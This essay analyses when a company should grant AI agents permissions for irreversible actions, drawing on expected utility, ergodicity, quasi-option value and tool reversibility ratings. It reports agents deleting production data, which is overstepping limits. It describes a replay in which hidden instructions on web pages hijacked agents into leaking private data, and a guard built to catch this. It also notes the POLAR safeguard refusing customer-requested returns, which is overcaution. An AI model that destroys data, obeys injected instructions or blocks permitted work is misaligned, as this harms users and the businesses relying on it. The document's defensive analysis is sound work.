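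The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of a reality series and found human error, a failed backup and no AI, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) had earlier reported a claim by unnamed sources that an AI agent deleted the finished edit, with many hundreds of days of work, a month before the premiere. People delete things too, so refusing an agent a permission removes only the extra risk it poses compared with whoever would do the job instead.

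These cases show how deletions happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the agents that worked on databases without trouble. Some of the stories also have weak sources. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026), which reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, relies on a Reddit post that its author later removed.

### Whether a deletion is irreversible

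A copy of PocketOS's data survived the deletion, but Crane couldn't reach it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's test, an action is reversible if whoever is acting has the authority to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help, so the deletion was irreversible for Crane and reversible for Railway. The restoration took about half an hour but came two days after the deletion, even though Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes.

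The recovery couldn't undo all the damage done in those two days. Getting a booking back on Sunday doesn't help a rental firm that had a customer at the desk on Saturday. TV4 has a similar problem. The raw footage survived and editors can cut the series again, but not in time for the planned premiere, so the launch has moved to 2027.

Access to backups can also depend on what a customer pays for. According to Replit's documentation, only people who can already edit a database may restore it, and only certain plans include scheduled backups. A command that merely inconveniences one customer could therefore cause another a permanent loss. To know the residual loss, *L*, a company has to find out where the copies are, who can restore them and how long that takes, preferably by doing a test restore.

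### A rare failure, many times a day

Permission B, from the earlier comparison, has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance per use of losing $10 million after all recovery. That sounds negligible, but agents work fast. At 1,000 uses a day, a company makes 365,000 uses a year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000 ≈ 0.31

or about 31 percent. Over two years it is 52 percent, and over five years 84 percent.

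Repetition alone doesn't make the expected-loss rule wrong, because the benefits add up too. If each use saves $12 of working time, permission B saves $4.38 million a year against an expected loss of $3.65 million. Permission A, with its 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000, has the same yearly totals.

But only permission A, with about 3,650 failures a year, reliably comes close to that average. Permission B has a 69 percent chance of costing nothing in a year and a 31 percent chance of costing $10 million or more. At the same pace, permission B would take 10,000 years to produce as many failures as permission A does in one year, and few companies could survive a bad decade before then.

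### Expected utility

The usual way to account for this is to average utility instead of dollars. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the decider, and its average is called expected utility. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring utility by the logarithm of wealth. On this measure, losing half of what you own is equally bad whether you start with $1,000 or $1 million, so each dollar matters more when you have fewer of them. Anyone with this kind of utility is risk-averse, meaning they would pay more than the expected loss to remove a risk.

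For a firm worth $10.1 million, one failure under permission B leaves $100,000. Its logarithmic utility falls by

ln(10,100,000) − ln(100,000) = ln(101) ≈ 4.615

With a chance of 1 in 1,000,000, the expected fall per use is 0.000004615. To turn this back into dollars, we need the certain payment *x* that would lower the firm's utility by the same amount. For small payments the fall is very close to *x* divided by the firm's wealth, so

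*x* ≈ $10,100,000 × 0.000004615 ≈ $47

Avoiding the risk of permission B is worth about $47 per use to this firm, although the expected loss is $10. Avoiding the risk of permission A is worth $10.0005 per use. If each permission brings a benefit of $12 per use, the firm should grant A and refuse B, while the expected-loss rule would grant both.

The result depends heavily on how much the firm owns:

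| What the firm is worth | Value of avoiding permission B's risk, per use |
|---|---|
| $10.1 million | $47 |
| $11 million | $26 |
| $20 million | $14 |
| $32 million | $12 |
| $100 million | $10.54 |
| $1 billion | $10.05 |

If permission B has a benefit of $12, a firm worth more than about $32 million should grant it and a smaller firm should refuse it. For a billion-dollar company, the expected-loss rule is almost exactly right.

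The figure of $47 is much less certain than the decision to refuse. If utility rises with the square root of wealth, a milder form of risk aversion, avoiding the risk is worth about $18 to the $10.1 million firm. If utility is minus one divided by wealth, a more cautious curve that economists also use, it is worth about $1,010. All three values are above $12. Logarithmic utility also gives strange results near zero wealth. A firm that would be left with a single dollar would value avoiding the risk at about $161 per use. For a firm that would be left with nothing, the value is infinite and it should refuse permission B whatever the benefit, even though nobody treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad.

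A working backup can matter more than any of these choices. Suppose the $10.1 million firm has an offsite copy that works 99 times in 100, and that when it works, a deletion costs only $50,000 in disruption. The expected loss per use falls from $10 to about 15 cents, and the value of avoiding the risk falls from $47 to about 52 cents. The firm can then grant permission B with a large margin. This works only if the agent can't destroy the copy along with the original. Crane was relying on a backup on the same volume as the data, which doesn't protect against deletion of the volume.

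Expected utility gives extra weight to losses that are large relative to what the decider has, whether or not they can be undone. It gives almost no extra weight to a permanent loss of $10 million at a billion-dollar company. It gives extra weight to irreversible harm only in that the largest losses can close the firm, and a closed firm can't earn its money back.

### Ole Peters and the single history

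The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists went wrong earlier, when they averaged over possible outcomes at all. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he describes a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50 percent on heads and lowers it by 40 percent on tails. The average gain is 5 percent per toss, so if you start with $100, your expected wealth after 100 tosses is about $13,000. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so with 50 of each, the most likely result, you end up with 52 cents. The average is high because a very few players become enormously rich.

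A quantity is ergodic if its average across many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, and Peters argues that a person or firm should focus on the average over time because each has only one history. He advises maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. When gains and losses are percentages of wealth, this is equivalent to maximising expected logarithmic utility, so Peters arrives at Bernoulli's formula without assuming anything about how people value money.

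His argument doesn't transfer directly to permission B, where the gains and losses are fixed sums. For fixed sums, his method reduces to the ordinary average of dollars, provided that the firm can keep going after any loss. The average fails as a guide here because the firm can go bankrupt. Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér developed the standard actuarial model of this problem for insurance companies. Under that model, a firm worth $10.1 million that saves the $12 from every use, has no other income and goes on using permission B for as long as it can has about a 61 percent chance of eventually going bankrupt. Under the same conditions, a firm worth $100 million gains the same average of $2 per use, but its chance of bankruptcy is just under 3 percent.

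Many decision theorists reply that Peters has refuted only the averaging of money, which Bernoulli had already given up. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions for consistent choice between gambles, which apply even to a gamble you face only once. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang similarly defended the theory in a 2020 reply to Peters, rejecting his claim that it depends on ergodicity. A firm can account for the harm of bankruptcy by giving it a very low utility. Decades earlier, the economist Paul Samuelson had argued that maximising long-run growth isn't right for everybody. Someone more cautious than logarithmic utility implies can reasonably prefer smaller bets, however long the game goes on.

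Peters objects that economists can fit a utility curve to almost any behaviour after the fact, whereas a growth rate depends on facts about the gamble. This objection is reasonable against theories that try to explain what people do. It is weaker for a company deciding whether to grant a permission, because the company has to judge how bad bankruptcy would be under either approach.

I think the decision theorists are right about the theory, but Peters's warning is still useful in practice. A vendor could truthfully tell customers that permission B gains them $2 per use on average. A small firm that took this average as a forecast of its own results would be making the mistake Peters describes.

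### Who bears the loss

Size protects a firm only if the possible loss doesn't grow along with it, and larger companies usually have more valuable databases. A company worth $1.01 billion that could lose $1 billion should value avoiding the risk at 4.7 times its expected loss, the same multiple as a $10.1 million firm that could lose $10 million, because both risk the same share of their wealth.

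Limited liability can reverse the argument for caution. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested in a company. If a firm worth $1 million uses permission B, a failure costs its owners $1 million, so their expected loss is $1 per use, and the other $9 falls on customers and creditors. Owners who consider only their own money would grant the permission for a benefit of $2. The firms least able to pay for a failure can therefore have the weakest financial reason to prevent one. Crane's customers, themselves small businesses, spent their Saturday on emergency work because of a token they didn't know existed.

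Shareholders with small stakes in thousands of companies come close to receiving the average that Peters warns about, since one bankruptcy hardly affects them. For them, the expected-loss rule is nearly right even for permission B, as long as the companies don't fail together. The rule is much less suitable for a founder whose savings are all in one company, or for its employees, because that company's bankruptcy could hurt them badly.

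Insurance can bring a single firm closer to the average too. If 10,000 firms each used permission B 1,000 times a day, an insurer could expect about 3,650 losses a year, which is as predictable as permission A's failures for one firm. It might charge $11 per use, including $10 for the expected loss. The $10.1 million firm, which should refuse permission B without insurance, could then grant it and keep $1 of the $12. The insurer would also see about ten failures a day, so within a few weeks it could closely estimate a failure rate that no single firm could measure in decades.

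But an insurance payout can't restore a rental firm's record of who booked which car. The insurer's calculation also holds only if the firms fail independently. If all 10,000 run the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week and bankrupt the insurer as well.

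## Rating 536 agent tools by whether their effects can be undone

A company can't work out the residual loss from an agent's mistake without knowing whether anyone could undo the mistake. Judging this for every action would be slow, so Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools in advance into five reversibility classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Each server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as tools for managing code on GitHub or taking payments through Stripe.

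### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Example of a tool call | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Show the code changes selected for the next commit (a saved snapshot of the code) | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Make the commit | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
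| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the selection of changes for the next commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Run a command that changes rows in a database | Act only with explicit authorisation |

Some of these ratings may look too strict without an explanation. Creating a table is in R2 because deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind. Clearing the selection is in R3 because a programmer may have selected only some of their edits to a file, and selecting the file again picks up all of them. The command that changes rows is in R4 because, when Waghmare and Sufi tried it, the database had made the change permanent before the tool returned, so the usual cancel command could not undo it.

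An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers. A company can sometimes move an action into R1 by saving the current state first. The software must confirm the save before the action runs, and if the save fails, the action goes back to its original class.

A saved copy can't do this for a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. They don't let companies lower that rating. Such an action always fails the third requirement.

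The rule reasonably describes what people can undo, but it doesn't measure how much harm the message does. An email inviting a supplier to lunch is in R4, and so is one that leaks the customer list. Losing the selection of changes for a commit might waste two minutes of a programmer's time, yet it is in a higher class than creating a table. So Waghmare and Sufi don't offer the classes as a replacement for judging severity. Somebody applying the expected-loss rule still has to estimate the damage, and the class helps to estimate how much of it will remain.

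### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi rated 115 of the 536 tools R4, which is 21 percent of all the tools and 57 percent of those that change anything. These are counts of tools, not uses, so they don't show that a fifth of what agents do is irreversible. The basic rating also reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so many individual calls deserve a lower one. The ratings are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance.

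Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of them (51 percent), were higher for 67 and lower for six. This is weak evidence for or against the draft's accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The match rate also understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which were the hardest to rate. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools raises the rate to about 74 percent.

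The disagreement over R1 matters more than either percentage. Sufi agreed with only one of the draft's 31 R1 ratings and rated the other 30 tools higher. Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval from R2 upwards and leaves R0 and R1 to the product's own rules. If Sufi's ratings are right, the draft's errors are concentrated in R1, where they would let an agent skip that approval.

### The tools' own labels

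MCP already has four yes-or-no labels for a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without labels counts as making destructive changes and dealing with the outside world. Under the standard, client software should distrust the labels unless it trusts the server, since a server could label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

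Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that interacts with outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if their changes were destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools whose hints they could compare, 118 landed in a different class from the registry's, 85 of them higher and 33 lower. If approval were required from R2 up, using the hints would add an approval prompt for 41 tools and remove one for 20. Ten tools that the researchers had rated irreversible were labeled read-only.

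We can't use this comparison to decide which rating is right, because it compares the labels with draft ratings. Some of the disagreement was also unavoidable, since no combination of hints translates into R2 and all 13 comparable tools in that class therefore had to differ. The hints can't record who can restore something, what that would cost or how long it stays possible.

A label on one tool also can't describe the risk of using several together. The MCP post cites the software developer Simon Willison, who warns about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Such an agent can follow an attacker's instructions on a web page and send the attacker the private data, even if each tool looks harmless alone.

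### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard against this danger. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers applied it to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and the rest from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

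The attacker achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked for approval of that action in all 29. A simple rule that asks before every change and allows every read would have asked in 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule with nine more prompts overall, but the extra prompts were concentrated in AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat, where all 11 attacks occurred. In the 21 harmless chat runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47, or by 38 percent, while in the office tasks the guard issued four fewer prompts than the simple rule. The guard caught more attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put stolen data into the address it opens. With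 web visits counted as ordinary reads, it caught 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule.

Even if the 29 cases were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10 percent. They aren't a random sample, because the researchers left out the 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to one action. The replay also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody reran the agents, so we don't know whether a user would have refused the action or what the agent would have done next.

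The reversibility classes didn't reduce the number of prompts either. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, 119 would have finished without a prompt under the guard, compared with 118 under the simple rule. Interrupting about 85 percent of successful tasks is a serious practical problem because people quickly stop reading prompts.

### Undoing an edit and losing a colleague's work

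Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works when somebody else has used the same file in the meantime. In one experiment, the software saved a copy of a text file and then made the agent's edit to one paragraph. A simulated colleague changed a different paragraph. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit and the colleague's work with it.
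- A cautious method, which restores the copy only if nobody has touched the file since, left the file alone and kept both edits.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's.

The results were the same for all four versions of the file. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged, so a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

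Residual loss should be measured against the file as it would now be if the agent had never made its edit, not against the file's earlier state. Restoring the saved copy fully returned the file to that earlier state, but it also erased the work the colleague had done since. If the agent's mistake would cost $50 to live with and the colleague's work was worth $400, restoring the copy replaces a $50 loss with a $400 one.

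Undoing a commit went wrong in a similar way. The standard method removes the latest commit from the history, which works while that commit is the agent's. After a colleague added another, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for failures, so their results don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use, but they do mean that a company should test its undo procedure with other people's later changes in place before relying on it to lower *L*.

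### POLAR: searching for a way back

Researchers were trying to make software agents avoid irreversible effects before language models could use tools. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to tool calls. Before a call runs, the program searches for a sequence of further calls that would reverse it, rather than looking up a fixed class for the tool.

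The search relies on rules that a person has written for each tool. A rule might state that one tool exactly reverses another, that an action is reversible only under certain conditions, or that a later action makes up for most of the damage. Each reversing step gets a score between 0 and 1. For a full reversal, the score is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule. For a partial one, it is

confidence × (1 − share lost)

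A step with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.81 if the loss is 10 percent and 0.72 if it is 20 percent. An action that permanently uses something up or sends something outside scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

POLAR scores a plan by its weakest step, so one irreversible effect is enough to block the plan, but small losses don't add up. Ten steps that each lose 10 percent get the same score as one. POLAR also doesn't carry out the reversal to check it, so a high score is only as reliable as the written rules.

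Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, scoring task completion from 0 to 1. The average score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

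The retail losses probably came from blocking actions that customers had asked for. POLAR blocked GPT-OSS-120B 150 times from returning delivered items and 103 times from exchanging them, because those actions have effects outside the system, even though those effects are what the customer wants. POLAR's score leaves out the benefit of the action, the chance that it is a mistake and the money at stake, so it can't distinguish a routine return from a disastrous one.

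POLAR's search for reversals may have contributed little to the airline gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact reversals. The airline tools have no such rules, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The model in that test still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. The difference is well within chance, but searching for a reversal showed no advantage over refusing almost everything. A likely explanation is that weaker agents make many changes they shouldn't, so blocking changes helps whatever the reason for the block. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the blocked calls were dangerous.

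### The double-counting objection

Because *L* already means residual loss, it is doubtful that an irreversible loss should count for more than a reversible one of the same size. Let *M* be the damage before any recovery and *r* the share of it that people manage to recover. The residual loss is

*L* = *M* × (1 − *r*)

If nothing can be undone, *r* is 0 and *L* equals *M*. Multiplying *L* by an extra irreversibility weight therefore counts the same harm twice.

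In the earlier example, the wrongly ordered parts left a residual loss of $10,000. Suppose another agent pays a fraudster's $10,000 invoice and the company recovers nothing. The residual loss is the same, but a rule that doubles irreversible losses would treat the fraud as a $20,000 loss.

Doubling can lead to worse decisions. If the fraud has a 1 percent chance per use and the bad order a 1.9 percent chance, the expected losses are $100 and $190. Doubling makes the fraud count as $200, so a company choosing between the two permissions would pick the one for ordering parts and lose $90 more per use on average.

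Most systems for scoring agents' actions avoid this mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses the formula above for severity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* multiplies the other factors by irreversibility once, so a fully reversible action scores zero. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' awareness of risk, scores harm and restorability separately and counts backups only under restorability. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) makes reversibility one part of a single severity scale.

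*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives tools a weight of 5.0 if their changes are irreversible and 2.5 if they are reversible, and it scores impact separately. This is reasonable if impact means the damage before recovery, but it counts irreversibility twice if impact means the damage that remains afterwards. Shi and colleagues score confidentiality, irreversibility and scope, then take the highest of the three. This method can't count irreversibility twice, but they give sending an email the maximum irreversibility score, so even an emailed lunch invitation gets the highest possible risk rating.

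The objection also has support from environmental law. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) treats irreversibility in the ordinary sense as just "an aspect of seriousness". Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent, but nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. Sunstein thinks irreversibility matters separately from seriousness only when the lost thing is unlike money or when people would benefit from keeping a choice open.

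### Replies to the objection

Defenders of extra weight can answer, with good evidence, that companies overestimate how much they will recover. Jer Crane's backups were on the volume his agent deleted, and in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments some undo commands destroyed later work. Nagaraj and Lee split *r* into the chance of noticing the damage in time and the chance of repairing it once noticed. If both are 90 percent, *r* is 81 percent and 19 percent of the damage remains. A company that ignores the chance of not noticing would expect only 10 percent to remain, and so estimate *L* at about half its true value. Attackers make this worse because they can hide the damage and try to outpace the repair. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative simulation, *r* falls from 85 to 25 percent during an attack, so the share of damage that remains rises from 15 to 75 percent.

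But these errors concern actions that people believe they can undo. If a company treats an action as irreversible, it has set *r* to 0 and can't have overestimated recovery. Extra weight on irreversible actions would therefore adjust only the estimates that don't have this problem. The proper remedy is to lower *r* for supposedly reversible actions until a test restore justifies a higher figure.

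A better reply is that some harms have no price. An agent might delete the only photographs of someone who has died, or reveal a patient's diagnosis to their employer. Sunstein argues that such losses differ in kind from a loss of money, though he doesn't think they are infinitely bad, since people routinely accept small risks to things they love.

A multiplier is still the wrong tool for such harms. If a company values the photographs at the $2 it costs to store them, a weight of five raises the loss to only $10, because the storage cost was the wrong value to start from. The company could instead ask their owner what the photographs are worth, or set a separate limit, as Nagaraj and Lee do. They track financial loss, data exposure and rule breaches on separate scales, and cap the probability of an irreversible catastrophe regardless of the benefit.

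Such a limit implies a dollar value for the harm. A company that gives up a $12 benefit to avoid a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of some harm is treating the harm as at least as bad as losing $12 million. That may be right for a patient's diagnosis but absurd for an old draft. The separate limit can justifiably be stricter than the expected-loss rule because money can't measure the harm, but not just because the harm is permanent.

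The reply that the objection can't answer concerns the lost chance to learn. *L* covers the damage when an action goes wrong, but an irreversible action also closes off later choices when it goes exactly as planned. That cost isn't in *p* × *L* at all, so including it counts nothing twice. It belongs in the rule as a separate amount:

*B* > *p* × *L* + *V*

where *V* is the value of being able to decide later. It can be zero for a permanent action if the company will learn nothing by waiting, and large for an action with a tiny chance of failure, so no fixed multiple of *L* can stand in for it.

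## The wilderness valley: what it is worth to wait before an irreversible step

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out how to value the later choices that an irreversible action rules out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness, such as an untouched valley, when nobody yet knows how much it is worth undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar decision about a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Building in the valley now would destroy the wilderness permanently, but if the owner waits a year, building is still possible and people may know more about what they would lose.

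### The two-period model

In the simplest version there are two periods, and the owner either develops the whole valley or leaves it alone. Development is permanent. The values in the first period are known, but those in the second depend on something uncertain, θ, such as whether a plant in the valley turns out to be useful in medicine. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the value of the land in each period, with a 1 in the brackets if it is developed and a 0 if it isn't. E stands for the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The owner has three values to compare:

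develop now: *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, θ)]

wait and learn θ: *u*₁(0) + E[max(*u*₂(0, θ), *u*₂(1, θ))]

wait but learn nothing: *u*₁(0) + max(E[*u*₂(0, θ)], E[*u*₂(1, θ)])

An owner who learns θ can pick the better use of the land in each case, instead of having to pick the use that is better on average. Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two lines, or how much more waiting is worth when the owner will learn θ. It can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore the information.

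Even an owner who isn't risk-averse should count quasi-option value, because the formulas average the values themselves. Expected utility does depend on risk aversion, and it hardly changes the decision of a billion-dollar company facing a $10 million loss. Economists already used "option value" for another quantity that depends on risk aversion, so Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish the two, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

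Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyzed a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, so plant breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit. Although the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation, quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion, so the owner should develop at once only if the immediate gain from developing exceeded that amount.

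Estimates of the value of waiting in real decisions vary widely. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more accounted for over 75 percent of the average amount they would pay. The OECD chapter warns that the sample was small.

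### An agent that may have a fault

The same model applies to permissions. Suppose a company could let an agent merge duplicates and delete dead entries in its customer database. This would save $10,000 of staff time in each half of the year. But there is a 1-in-10 chance that the agent has a fault that would make it delete records the company will need for its year-end audit. That would cost $120,000 in the second half of the year, whether the agent started in January or July. Nobody could restore the records, and stopping a faulty agent partway through wouldn't reduce the damage.

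In thousands of dollars, granting the permission now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 120 = 8

The benefit of 20 is larger than the expected loss of 12, so under the expected-loss rule the company should grant it.

Now suppose the company's engineers can test the agent on a copy of the database by July, and the test always reveals the fault. If the company waits for the result, it saves nothing in the first half. In the second half, it grants the permission to a sound agent and refuses a faulty one:

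0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better by 1. The company gives up 10 in the first half, but the 1-in-10 chance of avoiding a net loss of 110 is worth 11.

Without the test, the company would know no more in July than it does now. Granting the permission then would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the company would refuse and get 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9.

The value of deciding later is the missing amount *V* in the corrected rule, *B* > *p* × *L* + *V*. The benefit *B* is 20, the expected loss *p* × *L* is 12 and *V* is 9. The company should wait, because 20 is less than 12 + 9 = 21.

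A company has much less reason to wait if a good backup lets it recover from most of the damage. If the backup cut the residual loss from 120 to 50, granting the permission now would be worth 15, more than the 9 that waiting would still be worth.

### Two measures of the value of waiting

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed another measure in the 1990s, for companies deciding when to build a factory. They compared the chance to invest with a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't oblige them to. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is how much better off the company is if it can wait and learn than if it must choose now or never.

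In the agent example, a company that can wait gets 9. A company that has to choose now or never gets 8, because it would grant the permission. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 1, while the quasi-option value is 9.

Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but later work corrected this. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows exactly how they differ. To state the general rule, it adds a third quantity, simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. The company should act now only if the net value of acting now exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. For the agent, the net value is 8, quasi-option value is 9 and simple option value is 0, so the company should wait. Under the Dixit-Pindyck approach, the company should wait whenever the value is above zero, and here it is 1.

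The results change with the chance of a fault (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Chance of a fault | Grant now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | Grant now |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Wait |

If the chance of a fault is 5 percent, quasi-option value is well above zero, but the company should still grant the permission at once. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that people should subtract the value of the lost choice from the benefits of an irreversible action, not that such actions are always wrong.

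If there is a 20 percent chance that the agent is unsound, a company that follows the expected-loss rule would refuse the permission, because the expected loss of 24 is larger than the benefit of 20. But waiting is worth 8, since the agent is probably sound and the company can still use it in the second half. Counting the value of waiting can therefore make a company more permissive, by turning a permanent refusal into a temporary one.

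Quasi-option value is the right *V* for the corrected rule when simple option value is zero, as it is here. Using the Dixit-Pindyck value of 1 instead would give 20 > 13, and the company would wrongly grant the permission. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the most the company should pay a vendor to keep today's offer open until July, which is $1,000.

The company should also pay no more than $1,000 for the test in this example, because without the test it would grant the permission and expect to gain $8,000. If it treated the quasi-option value of $9,000 as a testing budget, it would spend far too much.

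### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So far the company has learned about the fault without using the agent on real records. Sometimes that isn't possible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, where only development produces it. A biologist can study the plants in a valley without building anything there, but an oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California.

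If learning depends on development, the case for doing some development now is stronger. How much stronger depends on how quickly a small amount of development produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was usually the more relevant case for wilderness, because the main uncertainty is about the value of preservation.

Both kinds of learning are common with agents. Testing an agent on a copy of the database is independent learning. But the copy may not show that the legal department looks up certain old entries every spring, so the company might discover the fault only by letting the agent work on live records.

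In that case, waiting without using the agent teaches the company nothing and is worth 0. Granting the permission for everything is still worth 8. The company could also run a trial on 5 percent of the records. Suppose this always exposes a fault before July, although the company can't undo the trial's share of the damage. The trial is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 6) = 8.95

The 0.5 is what the trial saves in the first half. A sound agent then takes over all the records and saves 10. A faulty agent keeps only its 5 percent of the records, where it saves another 0.5 and causes 6 in damage.

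The trial is worth 8.95, almost as much as the free test, which is worth 9. More generally, a trial on a share *s* of the records is worth 9 − *s*, so the company should run the smallest trial that still exposes the fault.

### When a trial is too small

That proviso is a strong one. Suppose the company has 10,000 records and a faulty agent wrongly deletes one in every 1,000, at random. Staff who check the trial notice any wrong deletion. A trial on 5 percent covers 500 records, so it has only a 39 percent chance of exposing the fault:

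1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

If no error appears, the company extends the permission to everything, and a faulty agent may then do most of its damage. In that case the trial is worth about 2.6, far less than the 8 from granting the permission at once.

| Share of records in the trial | Chance of exposing a fault | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 24% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 43% | 99% | 8.5 |
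| 100% (grant everything now) | Nearly 100%, but too late | 8.0 |

The best trial covers about 43 percent of the records, because a smaller one misses too many faults and a larger one exposes too many records to a faulty agent. Fisher and Hanemann made the same point about land, where the best amount of early development can lie between almost none and all of it, depending on how much people learn from each extra bit.

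A trial can also be too harmless to be informative, because limiting the possible damage often removes the conditions under which a fault would appear. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $50 for three months and finds no mistakes. The company would learn something about how the agent reads invoices, but little about whether a fraudster could trick the agent into paying $50,000, because no competent fraudster would waste the trick on $50. Similarly, a trial in which an agent only drafts emails can't show what happens when customers reply to them.

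### Staged permissions

Under a staged permission, an agent gets limited access first and more if the results are good. It might start on a copy of the data, then work on a small share of live records with a person checking them, and later receive a standing permission for all of them. Anthropic followed this pattern across groups of customers when it rolled out auto mode.

The example suggests that each stage should be large enough to have a good chance of exposing the fault people are worried about, and that someone has to look for it. If staff don't check the deleted records until the audit, they will learn about the fault too late, however many records the trial covers. The company should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to extend the permission and which would end the trial.

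If all copies of an agent share a fault, the company can find it by testing one copy thoroughly. But testing one copy can't reveal a problem that arises only when many act together, as when Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents all respond to the same price alert.

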